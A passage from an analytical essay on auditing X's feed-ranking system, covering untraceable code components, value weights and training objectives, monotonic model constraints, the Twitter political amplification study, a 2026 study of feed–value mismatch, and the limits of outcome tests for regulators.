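Tracing the code led 13 times to a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. The components that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them fell into the two least inspectable tiers, and adding Grok made this worse. The repository also contained code from 2023 that the live system no longer used, with 36 references to missing parameters. Anyone who didn't check which code was live would have counted those references as further gaps, and could easily have reported an abandoned rule as current policy.

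This audit covers code that X has since replaced, so its count of 13 doesn't apply to the 2026 repository. The August release moved many value weights from the second tier to the first, if production uses the published values. But the move to one large trained model means that reading the code explains less of the decision. Mick ran into the older problem in a later release, which he reads as removing the points for predicted replies from posts written to attract replies. He couldn't confirm that this change was in effect because the last switch wasn't in the public code.

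Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. A regulator could check by running a random sample of logged requests through the code and trained model the company hands over, then comparing the scores with the logged ones. The check requires the production model and its inputs, which a public repository doesn't contain.

### Value weights, objectives and removed inputs

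People can change a recommender's behaviour without understanding what its embeddings represent. The quickest way is to change the value weights, because a new weight applies from the next request without retraining.

*Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (*The Washington Post*, 2021) reports that Facebook once gave the angry reaction five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and that it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and didn't become less active on the site.

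Setting an action's weight to zero stops predictions of that action from adding to a post's score, but posts that provoke it can still rank high because they often attract other actions too. For example, if an angry reaction has a weight of 5 and a comment has a weight of 15, a post with a 10% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a comment scores 1.1. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the score to 0.6, which is still twice that of a calmer post with only a 2% chance of a comment.

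One also can't read a company's priorities directly from its value weights, since a large one may only make up for an action's rarity.

Training objectives change what a model learns. Elon Musk has announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend on a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Changing the retrieval model can do more than changing a value weight, because no weight can promote a post that the system never retrieves. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have. The new retrieval objective could have side effects, since an outrageous claim may also keep people reading to the end.

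Removing an input guarantees that the model can't respond to it directly. If X deleted the gender guess from every request, an auditor could verify the deletion by reading the code, but a user's history would still contain proxies for gender.

### Models with a guaranteed direction

Engineers can also build a monotonic model, in which a given feature can only raise, or only lower, the output. In logistic regression, they only need to constrain the sign of that feature's learned weight. For example, to ensure that reports never raise a video's predicted chance of a click, the software resets the weight on reports to zero whenever a training step makes it positive.

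In a neural network, the feature influences the output along many paths. One standard construction requires every weight along those paths to be zero or positive and uses activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. No layer can then turn an increase into a decrease, so the output can't fall when the feature rises. Feeding in the number of reports with a minus sign ensures that the output can't rise when reports increase. Some decision-tree software, including XGBoost, offers monotonicity as a setting.

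The guarantee covers every possible input, including groups of users that a test might miss, which no feature-importance report can do. But it doesn't set the size of the effect, so a model that ignores reports completely also meets the requirement, and training may well produce one if reports are rare. The guarantee also applies only while the other inputs stay the same, so a heavily reported video may still rise if reports tend to arrive together with comments.

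For a system like X's, a monotonic prediction isn't enough, because the final score combines many of them. Suppose several earlier reports mark a post as controversial. They raise the predicted chance of another report by 0.01 percentage points and the predicted chance of a reply by 1 point. With the August weights, the score changes by

−234 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.01 = −0.0234 + 0.05 = +0.0266

The post moves up even though the weight on reports is −234 and each prediction may be accurate. To guarantee that earlier reports never raise the score, engineers would have to constrain every output so that, as reports increase, the predicted probability can only fall for actions with positive weights and only rise for actions with negative weights. They would also have to check the later adjustments for author and variety.

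This makes predictions less accurate where the real relationship runs the other way, as it does for replies in the example, but it gives the company a rule it can state truthfully. That may be worthwhile for a few features that people care about, such as reports, but it isn't practical for a whole history of engagements, because no single number in it has an obvious right direction.

### Measuring political amplification at Twitter

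Outcome tests measure a recommender's effects on feeds or people, regardless of how it works internally. Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, published one of the largest in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline, it kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on the older reverse-chronological feed.

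The researchers compared the reach of posts by elected legislators in seven countries across the two groups. If a party's posts reach 10% of users on the old feed and 15% of an equivalent group on the ranked one, the amplification is 50%. In six of the seven countries, the ranked timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning US news sources. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderate parties.

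Twitter assigned users to the groups at random, so the ranked timeline caused the difference in reach, not differences between the users. But the researchers didn't establish why. The model might have picked up political leaning from users' histories, or right-wing legislators might have written posts that drew more replies, which the ranker would rank higher without representing politics. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it couldn't separate these explanations, which would call for different remedies.

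The comparison is also imperfect because users on the old feed still saw other people's reposts, and what those people chose to repost depended partly on the ranked timeline. X has since replaced the system the study examined.

### A 2026 audit of X and users' own values

NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reports on a more recent study of X, which Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein led and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers recruited 715 US adults who used X and recorded posts from two of their feeds with a browser extension. The Following feed shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, and the For You feed shows posts ranked by X's algorithm. An AI model rated the values each post expressed, and the researchers compared these with the values participants said they held.

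Posts in the Following feed generally matched the user's values. In the For You feed, the relationship between users' values and those in the posts was negative overall, and the mismatch was greater among Democrats. Content about order, tradition and following rules got more attention than content about caring for others and protecting the environment.

The researchers also proposed a cause. Over 24 hours of activity, people mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but they often replied to posts they disagreed with. A ranker that treats a reply as a sign of interest will then show them more posts they disagree with. X's former head of product similarly blamed the reply predictor for ragebait.

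This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. For You includes posts from accounts the user never chose to follow, so the two feeds draw on different pools of posts, and that alone could cause some of the mismatch. X could test the explanation by lowering the weight on replies for randomly chosen users and changing nothing else. If the mismatch shrank, replies would be at least part of the cause. The value ratings are also only as reliable as the AI model that produced them, although an error that affected both feeds equally would not create a difference between them.

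The conclusion of such an audit can depend on the comparison it uses. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test of Twitter's friend recommender in which simulated users that ignored the recommender ended up with more homogeneous networks than those that followed it. A feed that looks narrow compared with everything on the platform can therefore still be broader than what people would have chosen themselves.

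### Which check supports which claim

| Check | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of inputs | The model doesn't receive the user's gender directly | The listed inputs matter, or the model can't infer gender |
| Source code | The software applies a 25% discount to strangers' posts, if this code is live | The ranker favours one party |
| Trained parameters, with the code to run them | This model gives this post a higher score than that one | The post appears higher in the feed, after filters and other rules |
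| Importance report | Shuffling past click rate made this model less accurate on this data | A higher click rate raises a particular video's score |
| Internal analysis with probes or sparse autoencoders | The embeddings contain political leaning, and removing it changes the predictions | The list of concepts is complete, or users' opinions change |
| Outcome test with random assignment | The ranked feed changed what these users saw or believed | A particular feature caused the change, or the next version will do the same |

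The claims in the middle column depend on the company giving honest access. A company could omit an input from its list or supply a model it doesn't use. The outcome test is the hardest to fake, at least when outsiders collect the results from users' own screens.

### Whether outcome tests are enough

There is a good argument that overseers should measure outcomes and leave the rest to the company. People care about recommenders because of their effects on users and public debate, which an outcome test measures directly. The test works equally well on a model with a thousand features and on one that receives only a user's history. The company also can't dismiss the result by saying that nobody intended it or that politics isn't on the list of inputs. The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't depend on intent, and a company that faces a penalty for an outcome has a strong reason to find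 the cause itself.

I'd expect this argument to hold for deciding whether a problem exists. It is weaker on three practical matters.

Outcome tests cover only the outcomes and groups that somebody thought to measure. Within a day of the release, a person reading the code found that a spam rule ignores threads started by small accounts, which a study of users' values wouldn't reveal. If a harm affects one group in a thousand, an average over 715 people won't show it.

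Test results also go out of date. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a paper on the poor reproducibility and short-term validity of TikTok audits. If Mick's readings are right, X keeps changing its value weights, so a test of the August feed can't establish how a later feed behaves. With the code and the trained model for both dates, an auditor could at least tell which parts had changed and rerun stored requests through each version.

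Someone also has to choose a remedy. If the For You feed conflicts with users' values because replies count for too much, lowering the value weight for replies may be enough. If the retrieval model is finding the wrong posts, changing that weight will do little, and the company will have to retrain the model. Trying every remedy on live users would be slow, and some remedies would make the feed worse for the people in the test.

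Another weakness of outsiders' outcome tests is that most compare groups of people, or feeds, that differ in several ways at once, because only the platform can assign versions of the ranker at random. An overseer who could require a randomized experiment would learn more from it than from another list of inputs. X already has some of the code it would need. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August code can assign each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 stable groups and withhold a chosen percentage for experiments, though the percentage is currently set to zero.
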